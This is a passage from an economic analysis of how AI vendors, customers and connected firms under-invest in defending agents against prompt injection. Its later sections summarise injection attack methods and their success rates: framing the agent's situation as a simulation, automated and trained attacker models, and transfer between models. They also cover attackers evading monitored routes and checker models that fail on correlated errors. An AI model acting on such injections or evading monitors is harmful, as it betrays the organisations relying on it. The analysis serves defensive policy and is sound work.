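In *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags and Johnson test whether training managers to see how their security depends on others could reduce under-investment. Their model has one expert player, and the rest are naive. A naive player compares the cost of protection with his own expected loss and ignores everybody else. The expert knows that one unprotected player exposes the whole network, and chooses accordingly.

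Suppose ten players would each lose 100 in a breach. Protection costs 5 and works only if everyone protects, while backups cost 20 and cancel the loss. Each player's chance of being attacked is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only he knows it. Nine players are naive and protect if they expect to lose more than 5. The tenth is an expert who takes the others' choices into account. All nine naive players protect with a probability of 63%, so the expert protects only if he expects to lose more than about 8. If he expects to lose more than about 41, he buys backups instead of protection, which makes him the weakest link for the other nine despite his high risk of attack.

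Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues vary the number of experts in *Are Security Experts Useful?* They leave backups out of the main analysis, and each player's expected loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The table applies their formulas to six players in the weakest-link game when each player knows only their own expected loss.

| Cost of protection | Network safe with six naive players | Network safe with six experts |
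|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 63% |
| 7 | 65% | 0% |

An expert who expects to lose 6 won't pay 5 for protection that another player may make useless. The other experts expect this, so they protect only against larger expected losses, which makes everyone's protection even less reliable. When protection costs 5, this continues until experts protect only if they expect to lose at least 7.3. When it costs more than about 6.7, this continues until no expert protects. Naive players keep paying because they don't realize that their money may be wasted.

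Experts also lower protection when efforts add up or when only the best effort counts. Under total effort, measured as an average, each of six experts protects only if he expects to lose at least six times the cost of protection. Under best shot, an expert who doesn't know the others' losses never protects if the group includes a naive player, because he expects that player to protect. If protection costs 20, six naive players almost always protect the network, but five experts and one naive player protect it only 80% of the time.

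These experts differ from naive players only in understanding how the players depend on one another. Real security specialists are usually also better or cheaper at protecting systems, so the model gives a firm no reason to dismiss its specialists. It does suggest that teaching managers about weakest links could reduce their spending unless they also have some way to commit together. Johnson and colleagues find that six experts who share costs would protect the network nearly every time at either price in the table. If players know one another's losses, adding selfish experts doesn't change protection under weakest link or best shot.

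### Departments inside one firm

A firm can fall into the same trap when its departments run their own agents. Suppose ten departments each have an agent that can open the customer records. Each unprotected agent has a 10% chance of causing a breach, which would cost the firm 1,000. The firm divides that loss equally among the departments. Protecting an agent costs its department 8.

If the other nine departments have protected their agents, the tenth saves the firm 100 by doing the same. Its own share of that saving is 10, more than the 8 that protection costs, so it pays. If none of the others has, the chance of a breach is 61% when the tenth protects its agent and 65% when it does not. Protection then saves the firm 39 but the department only 3.9, so it doesn't pay. Protecting all ten agents would cost 80, while protecting none leaves an expected loss of 651.

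The firm always gains from the protection, since every 8 spent saves it at least 39, but each department counts only a tenth of the saving. If the firm covered breaches from a central fund without charging the departments, no department would protect its agent even if all the others did.

Kunreuther and Heal apply the model to divisions that can bankrupt their parent company. A single trader in the Singapore branch of Barings destroyed the bank, and the actions of Arthur Andersen's Houston branch largely caused the accounting firm's collapse. In both cases, a small part of the organization took risks that the whole had to bear, though neither involved hacking. Kunreuther and Heal say that a major reason firms exist is to deal with such spillovers, although a decentralized firm may struggle to do it. This is one more reason to set the budget for protecting agents centrally.

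### Flaws that only one party needs to find

Some security work, such as searching for software flaws, avoids this under-investment because one party can do it for everybody. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase access to its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

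Finding a particular flaw is close to a best-shot good. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Once its developers fixed the flaw, nobody else needed to look for it. Another search would have helped only if it found a different flaw, so the search as a whole lies between best shot and total effort. Free-riding does less harm here because a party with a strong model and a large stake in the result has reason to search even if others don't. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do the work, since it sells the model and planned to charge participants once the credits ran out.

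Repairing flaws has been slower than finding them. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had patches. Anthropic expected many more patches, because most of the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw had not yet passed, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, several maintainers said they lacked the staff to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

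A patch also protects only the machines whose owners install it. If ten connected firms run the same flawed program and nine install the patch, an attacker can break into the tenth and reach the others from there. So even after one party finds the flaw, each firm's security can still depend on what the others do, although with a patch available each needs to spend much less to protect itself.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider program that gives security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models. The same approach would help less with prompt injection. A patch to OpenBSD closes one known hole, but a model trained to refuse one injection may still be vulnerable to the same request in different words.

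## How should vendors and customers share the work?

For most agents, only the vendor can keep training the model against reworded prompt injections, and each improvement reaches every customer at once. Customers who run an open-weight model can also train it themselves. Only the customer can set the agent's access, since a vendor can't know, for example, that a company keeps its payroll in a shared folder. Either party can add filters. How much each party does depends on what it gains from the other's work.

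### Two layers around one agent

Suppose the vendor's hardening stops an injection with probability *a*, and the customer's access limits stop it with probability *b*. Either layer is enough to stop the attack. If they fail independently,

protection = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A layer of strength *a* costs *ca*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the one before. Going from 10% to 20% costs three times as much as the first 10%. If stopping the attack is worth *V* to each party, the vendor chooses *a* to maximize

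*V*[1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] − *ca*²/2,

which gives *a* = *V*(1 − *b*)/*c*. The customer faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose *V*/(*V* + *c*).

With *V* = 4 and *c* = 10, each layer stops 29% of attacks and the two together stop 49%. At the social optimum, each layer would stop 44% and the two together would stop 69%.

In the simultaneous game with a vendor and a customer, every unit of effort was equally burdensome, and one party did all the work. Here both parties work because their first steps are easy. They still free-ride, because a stronger layer of defense from one party makes the other's layer less useful.

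The vendor's layer also protects other customers. Suppose hardening a general model costs ten times as much, so *c* is 100 for the vendor and still 10 for each customer. Stopping an attack on a customer is worth 4 to that customer and 1 to the vendor.

| | Vendor's layer | Each customer's layer | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 customers, equilibrium | 3% | 39% | 41% |
| 5 customers, social optimum | 14% | 43% | 51% |
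| 15 customers, equilibrium | 10% | 36% | 42% |
| 15 customers, social optimum | 60% | 20% | 68% |

With 15 customers, the vendor should do most of the work, because the same effort helps all of them. In equilibrium it does very little, since it receives only a fifth of the benefit. Tripling the number of customers raises the optimal level of protection by 17 points but the equilibrium level by only about one point.

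The incentives are different when the attack fails only if both layers hold, as when vendor and customer each store keys to the same data. Protection is then *a* × *b*. Suppose *V* is 8 and *c* is still 10. The vendor's best choice is 0.8*b* and the customer's is 0.8*a*. Each wants to do less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing, even though each would pay 5 and gain 8 if both built perfect layers. If *V* were above 10, perfect layers on both sides would also be an equilibrium, but doing nothing would remain one.

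A vendor has less reason to harden its model when a customer limits its agent's access, but more reason to guard its own keys when the customer guards theirs.

### Who commits first

So far, both parties have chosen their effort at the same time. Varian also works out what happens when one party chooses first and the other sees that choice. In the example, the vendor has 10 at stake and the customer has 20, each unit of effort costs 1, and their efforts are added together.

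| Who commits first | Vendor's effort | Customer's effort | Chance of no breach | Vendor's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0 | 3.00 | 95% | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Customer | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 6.7 | 18.0 |

If the vendor commits first, it does nothing, because it knows the customer will then put in 3.00 units. If the customer commits first, it can leave the work to the vendor, which will put in 2.30 units rather than go without protection. The customer gets five points less security but saves 3.00 units of effort, for a net gain of 2 units. As under best shot, a customer with more than about 49 units at stake would do the work itself.

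The customer's plan works only if the customer can't abandon it. Otherwise, it would top up the vendor's work, as in the simultaneous game, where Varian notes that the customer's threat to free-ride isn't credible. A vendor that expects this will do nothing.

In most product releases, the vendor acts first. It trains a model, publishes some test results and puts the model on sale, and customers then decide what to let their agents do. The vendor's choice is also harder to change, because retraining a model takes much longer than tightening a permission. The customer should therefore expect to do much of the defensive work.

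After the first release, it is less clear who moves first. By the time the vendor trains its next model, many customers have built their agents around broad access and may be unwilling to change them. If the vendor expects that access to stay as it is, the customers have in effect moved first. A large buyer can also move first on purpose by announcing that it won't restrict its agents and will buy only a model that is safe without restrictions. Nobody appears to have measured how vendors respond in either case.

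Varian concludes that security is highest when the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost moves first. Here that is the vendor, so the usual order of releases is the better one. If the stakes were reversed, with 20 for the vendor and 10 for the customer, a vendor moving first could sell a weakly hardened model and leave the customer to bring security up to 90%. A vendor with many customers could easily have the larger stake.

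Moving first is also an advantage in the two-layer model. If the vendor commits first, it cuts its layer from 29% to 12%, knowing the customer will raise its own to 35%. Combined protection falls from 49% to 43%. The vendor gains slightly, but the customer loses more.

When security depends on the lower of two efforts, as with shared keys, it helps if the vendor and customer choose their efforts in turn, and either can go first. Whoever goes first chooses 2.30 units, the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the other will match it. Choosing in turn also prevents them from both ending up at zero effort, which can happen in the simultaneous game.

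### When the customers compete

A vendor may harden its model so that it can charge customers more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one vendor that supplies several competing firms. The vendor first chooses how much to spend on safety, for example on collecting training data. Each firm then bargains with the vendor over the fee, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to produce. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firms money but cost the vendor nothing directly.

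A firm's accident costs fall in proportion to

1 / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the vendor's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the vendor's general data fits any one firm's tasks less well than the firm's own. β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Each firm tops up the vendor's contribution to a fixed total, so if the vendor does more, the firm does less until it does nothing.

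Suppose ten firms each top up their safety to 8 units, ρ is 1/2, and a unit of data costs everyone 1. Suppose also that the vendor and each firm split the gains from their deal equally through a subscription fee. The vendor then recovers only half of what its work saves each firm in data collection.

| | Vendor's data | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Each firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
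| Vendor's own choice | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Cheapest for the whole industry | 25 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The vendor does a quarter of what it should, but the firms' products are equally safe in both rows. The only loss is the extra 6.25 the industry spends. The firms would gladly pay the vendor to do the extra work, but each bargains alone and doesn't want to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to its rivals.

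If the vendor does so much safety work that the firms add none, its choice determines how safe the products are. Tsoy finds that in that case the vendor may do less or more than is best for the industry, because rivalry raises what the firms will pay for a safer model.

The type of fee also affects how much the vendor invests. When a vendor charges by the token, each firm's costs rise with its output, and the firm loses sales to competitors. A dollar of fees then costs the firm more than a dollar, so the vendor can collect less in fees and invests less. If the ten firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the vendor gathers 4.1 units of data instead of 6.25.

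The firms tend to do more on safety than is best for their combined profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. With the same ten firms and β = 1, each aims for twice the level of safety that would maximize industry profit. That may not be too much for everyone else, since it is only about 3% above the level that is best when consumers' gains from the products also count, and that comparison leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

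Tsoy sketches an extension of the model in which competition between vendors doesn't change these levels. Competition gives the firms a better alternative and so lowers the fees they pay, but a vendor's reward for one more unit of safety stays the same.

### When a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result when they analyze one vendor and one specialist firm that adapts the vendor's AI model. The two firms first agree how to divide the revenue. The vendor then brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety.

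The table uses the simplest numbers for their model. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two parties share it equally.

| Minimum safety required | Vendor's level | Final level | Vendor's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the vendor, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

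With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so any work by the vendor makes the final product safer and brings in more revenue. Suppose a rule then sets a minimum safety level of 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The vendor can now do nothing and still take half the revenue, because the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway. The vendor's payoff rises slightly and the product becomes less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of the revenue, unless one party takes all of it, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

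A minimum of 1.00 for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the vendor does only enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. Requirements on both parties double the level of safety and leave both better off than with no rule. They couldn't have reached this result through an informal promise, because once the vendor had reached 0.50, the specialist would have gained most by adding only 0.25 more.

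Tsoy finds that a minimum for the firms' products does not backfire. It either changes nothing, because the products already exceed it, or leads the vendor to invest more. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the quadratic costs in their model and to its not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Their model does include bargaining, but over shares of revenue and before anyone has done any work.

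The form and timing of the payment seem to matter more than the quadratic costs. Suppose the same vendor and specialist agree on a flat fee after the vendor has done its work, and split the gain equally. The specialist keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.50. The vendor still does 0.25, because it can charge for half of what its work brings in. The product reaches 0.75, so a minimum below that changes nothing. A higher minimum makes the vendor do more, because its work saves the specialist money and it can charge for part of the saving. The weak rule therefore no longer backfires, though costs are still quadratic.

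Agent vendors mostly charge by the token or by subscription, which is closer to Tsoy's model. A company that builds an agent and sells it through a vendor's store for a share of revenue would be closer to the other model. Neither model fits exactly, because most customers pay a listed price and don't bargain.

### What an attacker would change

Tsoy models unintentional accidents, which become more frequent as firms use the AI model more and less frequent as safety data accumulates. Attackers who write injections look for wordings that the training data missed, so their success rate needn't follow the formula's smooth curve. A single malicious email can also expose a company's whole customer list, even if the company rarely uses its agent.

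An attacker who chooses his victim makes competition between firms fiercer. Suppose two rivals each lose 10 a year to accidents. If one halves its accident rate, it loses 5 and the other still loses 10, apart from any lost sales. If they instead lose a combined 20 a year to a thief who always attacks the weaker firm, the more careful firm loses nothing and the other loses all 20. Firms that already spend more than is best for the industry would then spend still more, as in the weakest-target game.

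The vendor might also do more. If thieves prefer the customers of the vendor with the weakest model, firms will pay extra for a model that is harder to hijack. But a vendor gains this advantage only by outdoing its competitors, so part of the vendors' spending would move attacks from one vendor's customers to another's.

The firms in the model can respond to accidents only by adding safety data. When the threat is an attacker, a customer may be better off removing some of the agent's access. Tsoy's formula lets the vendor's and customer's contributions replace each other unit for unit, which may not hold for the vendor's extra training and the customer's access limits.

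### What buyers can see

Tsoy assumes that firms know how safe the vendor's AI model is when they negotiate the fee. If they couldn't tell, they wouldn't pay more for a safer model, and a vendor that loses nothing from accidents would have no reason to make its model safer. How much vendors invest in safety therefore depends partly on how much buyers can learn about it.

Published injection results give buyers some information, but results from fixed attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. A customer misled by them will build too weak a layer of its own. In the two-layer model, suppose a test with old attacks suggests that the vendor's layer stops 90% of injections, but it stops only 50% of those an adaptive attacker would write. The customer builds a layer that stops 4%, for total protection of 52%. Had it known the true figure, it would have built one that stops 20%, for a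 total of 60%. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask for results from adaptive attacks on tasks like their own, and to assume a lower figure than reported if the vendor has tested only fixed attacks.

Contracts show how much of the loss a vendor has agreed to bear. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have a section on "dots", which are autonomous agents that act for the user, and related features. The customer decides what access and authority to give the agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The customer must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, and take responsibility for their purchases. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in such documents, dates these duties to September 30.

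Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether a person should review the model's output before the output is used. Anthropic provides the services "as is". According to ConductAtlas, these terms took effect on June 17, 2025, before much of the evidence on hijacked agents appeared.

Both companies promise to cover some intellectual property claims that outsiders bring against their customers, such as a claim that the model's output copies someone's work. These promises do not cover a customer whose hijacked agent leaks other people's records. OpenAI withdraws its promise if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and makes none for services it is still testing.

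Contracts also cap damages. Anthropic limits either side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's agreement for business customers, dated January 1, 2026, also limits liability to 12 months of fees and excludes indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas's summary. If a company pays $60,000 a year and a hijacked agent causes a $400,000 breach, the company would bear at least $340,000 even if the vendor were entirely to blame, and probably more because of the exclusions. The caps apply only as far as the law allows, and large customers may negotiate better terms that aren't public.

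These terms make sense for access, which the customer controls, but they do less to encourage hardening, which the customer can't do for itself. Suppose, in the two-layer model, that the vendor and the customer each lose 4 in a successful attack, and the contract makes the customer bear all 8.

| | Vendor's layer | Customer's layer | Protection | Spending | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
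| Each bears 4 | 29% | 29% | 49% | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Customer bears 8 | 0% | 80% | 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Social optimum | 44% | 44% | 69% | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Protection is highest when the customer bears the whole loss, because one party then takes all of it into account. But the customer spends 3.2 on protection and uses only its own layer, although the first steps of the vendor's layer would have cost much less. In practice, this means cutting off so much access that the agent loses much of its usefulness. The result also depends on the customer bearing the vendor's former share of the loss, which is 4. If outsiders, such as the people whose records leaked, bear that share instead, neither party takes it into account, and protection drops to 40%.

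Moving the loss back to the vendor wouldn't necessarily help either. In an extension of Tsoy's model in which each firm and the vendor negotiate the fee and the firm's own safety work together, shifting part of the firms' existing accident costs to the vendor raises the fees by the same amount and changes nothing else. Vendors and customers don't negotiate standard terms this way. Those terms require the customer to oversee its agent but don't set how much either party must do.

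Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies that can insure and guarantee what agents do to become more valuable as agents take on more work. A vendor could start with a narrow guarantee, such as promising that no more than a stated share of attacks will succeed in a named adaptive test, and refunding a year's fees if a new release does worse. This would give the vendor a reason to keep hardening its model after the sale, while the customer would still bear the losses from giving an agent too much access.

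## What changes when many organizations run the same model?

When hundreds of companies run the same model, an attacker can do the work of finding an injection once and then send it to all of them. An injection that works on one company's agent may work on the others', so a vendor that guarantees its model's resistance to attack could owe refunds to all its customers at once.

### One search, many victims

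Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 searching for an injection that works on 10% of the model's customers, and each success brings in $500. Sending the injection costs almost nothing. The attacker then earns an average of $50 per customer and breaks even at 400 customers.

| Customers running the model | Search cost per customer | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | −$15,000 |
| 400 | $50 | $0 |
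| 1,000 | $20 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $480,000 |

An attacker wouldn't spend $20,000 to steal $500 from one company. A small company may therefore be safe if it runs a rare model but not if it runs a popular one, because the attacker can reuse the same attack on many companies. The 401st customer makes the attack worthwhile against the other 400, but has no reason to consider that harm when it picks a model.

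If the vendor's hardening doubles the search cost, the break-even point moves to 800 customers. That would protect a vendor with 500 customers but would hardly reduce the thief's profit from attacking one with 10,000. If every customer restricted its agent enough to cut the prize to $100, the break-even point would rise to 2,000. If only one customer does so, it limits its own loss, but the thief still attacks because the money he steals from the others covers the cost of his search.

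The vendor can still make the attack unprofitable by fixing the model quickly. If the vendor blocks the injection after it has reached 300 customers, the thief has earned only $15,000, less than the attack cost. But a thief who emails all 1,000 customers on the same night finishes before the fix arrives.

These calculations assume that one injection works on customers with different tools and tasks. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, one contestant wrote injections that described the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes in wording, these injections worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GPT-5 to search for a single injection that would work across many tasks. Each run took about 2.4 hours. The injections it found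 succeeded 45% of the time against a small open-weight model, and did nearly as well on travel bookings, which the search had left out. Against GPT-5 itself they succeeded 4.7% of the time, and never on travel bookings. On a resistant model, an attacker may need a new search for each kind of customer.

### The same average loss, a different worst year

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a breach this year. The table compares the case where their agents fail independently to the case where all the agents share one flaw.

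| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms breached | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is breached | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more are breached | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are breached | Practically zero | 1% |

Each firm faces the same 1% risk in both columns, so it has no reason of its own to avoid the popular model. That would change only if breaches at other firms also affected it, for example by keeping all the repair specialists busy.

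Whether failures are independent matters to an insurer that covers all 100 firms. If each breach costs $100,000, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year in either case. With independent failures, a reserve of $400,000 covers every claim in 99.7% of years. With a shared flaw, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $10 million in the other 1%. A regulator has a similar concern. If one bank stops making payments, its customers can go to another, but not if all the banks stop on the same day.

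Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, turn this into a formula. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Each agent suffers some harm of its own, averaging μ, and with probability *p* a common shock does harm *M* to every agent. As the number of agents grows, their separate harms average out, and the expected shortfall per agent approaches

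*Mp*/(1 − τ) + μ,

where 1 − τ is the share of cases that counts as the worst, and *p* is no larger than that share. In their example, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and μ is 0.15. The shock accounts for three of the worst five points, so the shortfall is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. The average loss is only 0.18. Without the shock, adding agents would bring the shortfall down to 0.15, but with it, no number of agents brings it below 0.75.

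### When the attacker picks the shared model

The common shocks considered so far happen by chance, like a faulty update. Nagaraj and Lee let an attacker choose between the shared model and a single organization. He prefers the shared model once it has enough users for his gains to cover the extra cost, the greater risk of punishment and the profit he could have made from the single organization. In the $20,000 example, a thief who could earn $5,000 from one company instead would need 500 customers rather than 400. If he also counted the added risk of arrest as a $10,000 loss, he would need 700. Attackers who want disruption rather than money care less about these factors. In the paper's example, a profit-seeker switches to the shared model once there are 36 agents, and a disruptor once there are 5.

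The attacker also tries harder as the potential gain grows. The table shows the shortfall in the example if the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of agents.

| Agents on the model | Chance of attack | Shortfall per agent | Shortfall if the chance stays at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 5% | 1.15 | 0.75 |
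| 2,000 | 100% | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Beyond 100 agents, the shortfall stops rising only because attacks already make up all of the worst 5% of cases. An attack continues to become more likely until it is certain at 2,000 agents.

The result depends on the prize growing with every agent while the cost of the attack stays the same. But a vendor with more customers has more money and more reason to harden its model. If each new customer led the vendor to raise the search cost by more than $50, the attack in the first example would never be profitable, however popular the model became. Nobody appears to have measured whether the prize or the search cost grows faster.

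Past incidents may be a poor guide to the worst case. In another of the paper's examples, disruptors have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 10, which is more than any thief causes. The average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases is then 10, whatever the thieves do. Most recorded incidents come from thieves, so an insurer that set its prices from past claims would charge too little. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these numbers for illustration, and they say the attacker's abilities are the biggest unknown.

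### Does detection push attackers toward irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that spending on detection pushes attackers toward irreversible harm. In their model, an attacker divides one unit of effort between a route the defender monitors and a hidden route. They treat the hidden route as the source of irreversible harm. Each unit of detection spending cuts the return on the monitored route by 63%. The table applies their formula to their example.

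| Detection spending | Effort on hidden route | Harm, monitored route | Harm, hidden route | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The harm from the hidden route does rise from 0.15 to 0.40, but total harm falls by more than half. The first unit of detection makes matters worse only if hidden harm counts more than about 4.7 times as much as the other kind. That could be true of a bank that can reverse false payments but can't make leaked records secret again.

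The shift also requires the attacker's total effort to be fixed. If the attacker could buy unlimited effort at a constant price, he would put the same amount into the hidden route however much effort the defender put into detection. A hidden route may also cause harm that can be undone. A false refund may go unnoticed for a year and then be easy to recover, while a company may notice a leak within minutes and still be unable to undo it.

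### The under-investment theorem

The paper's Theorem 5.22 concerns firms that can infect one another. Each firm chooses how much prevention to buy, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. Prevention makes a breach less likely to start at that firm but doesn't keep out breaches from its partners. Breaches spread along fixed connections and weaken enough at each step for every chain to die out.

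Suppose any harm at one of two firms causes half as much harm at the other. A breach that starts at Firm A does 1 unit of harm there, 0.5 at Firm B, 0.25 back at A, and so on, for a total of 1.33 at A and 0.67 at B. Firm A counts only its own 1.33 when deciding how much to spend on prevention, although the breach does 2 units of harm in total. If each firm buys 0.3 units of prevention per unit of harm it counts, each buys 0.4 units, but 0.6 each would be best for the pair.

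In general, a firm's shortfall in defensive effort is proportional to the total harm it passes to others, directly and through other firms, so the best-connected firms fall furthest short. In a simulated network of 200 firms, raising every firm to the best level of effort cut expected harm by 39%.

Harms add up in this model, so each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Assuring a firm that its partners will protect themselves doesn't change that choice, unlike in the game where each of two firms would protect itself if it trusted the other to do the same. The theorem also assumes that only prevention changes the rate at which breaches start. If attackers instead choose the least protected firm, firms may overspend, as in the weakest-target game.

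Running the same model probably makes the spread worse, because an injection that has hijacked one agent is more likely to hijack the next, but the theorem doesn't include this effect.

### Would a second model help?

Using more than one model as a remedy can make a company easier to attack. If two agents on different models do the same job and both have access to the customer records, the second agent is one more way in, as with the twelve departments' email agents. If each has an independent 1% chance of following a thief's instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, and a thief who learns which model is weaker can write to that one.

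Requiring a second model to approve the first one's actions can lower the risk, but it helps less when both models fail on the same attacks. If each model fails on 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks succeed. If the second model falls for half of the injections that fooled the first, 0.5% succeed. Adding more copies of the same checker doesn't solve this. Nagaraj and Lee show that if half of the variance in each monitor's errors comes from a source they all share, ten monitors remove only 45% of the variance and a hundred remove 49.5%.

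A whole industry could also benefit if its firms used different models. If the 1,000 customers in the earlier example were divided equally among three models, an injection that worked on only one of them would bring in about $16,700, less than the $20,000 cost of the search. But if it worked at least a tenth as well on the other two models, the attack would cover that cost. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how well attacks transfer from one model to another.

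### How well attacks transfer

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small model to write injections, first against GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, and finally GPT-5.6 Terra. Training directly against Terra failed because no attempt succeeded, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. They then tested the attacker, without further training, against six other models on 560 test cases.

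| Target model | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, used in training | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with added injection training | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Even against Gemini, a single attempt succeeded about a third as often as against Terra, well above the one-tenth ratio at which attacking three models would become profitable. The attacker wrote new injections for each case, so its skill at writing them transferred, rather than the injections themselves. A thief can therefore spread the fixed cost of training over several vendors' customers.

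A new release doesn't necessarily force an attacker to start again. After more training against Muse Spark 1.2, the trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of cases. It then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3, although Meta had reported that this version resisted injections better. According to Kurakin and colleagues, injections from such trained attackers tend to lack variety, which may make them easier to filter.

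Individual injections transfer too, but mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on other models. The contest figures may overstate transfer somewhat, because contestants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another.

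If Opus 4.5 does the work and a weaker model checks it, the checker would miss roughly half or more of the few attacks that get through. If the weaker model does the work and Opus 4.5 checks it, the checker would catch nearly all the attacks that get through, until attackers started writing injections for the checker as well. These estimates are rough because the models in the contest were doing a task, not looking for attacks.

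Other tests found much less transfer. Hofer and colleagues also built injections token by token, guided by the internal calculations of a small Qwen model. The resulting text, much of it gibberish, worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the asymmetry because the source model was weak, and gibberish tuned to one model's calculations probably transfers less well than a persuasive story. Between models of similar strength, transfer can be almost complete. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that deceptive web pages tuned on one small open-weight model hijacked agents on two others 84% to 95% of the time.

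The software around the model also matters. *QueryIPI* (2025) describes an attack on coding agents that succeeded 26% of the time on average across different underlying models. An exploit that relied on GitHub Copilot joining its tool descriptions into a single line stopped working when the underlying model changed.

Partial transfer also makes model diversity less effective at stopping an injection from spreading between connected agents. Suppose each hijacked agent writes to four others and has a 50% chance of hijacking each, so it causes two more hijackings on average. By a standard result that Nagaraj and Lee use, an outbreak in a large random network stays small if this average is below 1, but if the average is 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. If the agents are divided equally among three models and the injection works on only one, the average drops to 0.67 and the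 outbreak dies out. If the injection works half as well on the other two, the average is 1.33 and a large outbreak still reaches about 45% of the agents. Three models contain the outbreak only if the injection works less than a quarter as well on the other two.

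## Which rules and incentives could correct under-investment?

A company that adopts a popular model makes attacks on the model's other users more profitable, and nobody charges it for that harm. Similarly, vendors, toolmakers and connected firms under-invest because each bears only part of the loss it could prevent. A government can make them pay damages after a breach, tax or subsidize their effort beforehand, or require a minimum standard of defense. Which of these works depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

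### Fines and damages

In the total-effort game between a vendor and a customer, the vendor had 10 at stake and the customer 20. Even when the vendor could do the work for 0.6 per unit and the customer for 1, the customer did all of it and got 95% security for 3.00. Varian would fine the party with the lower cost, here the vendor, by the amount the other party loses in a breach. Calling the vendor party 1, it then maximizes

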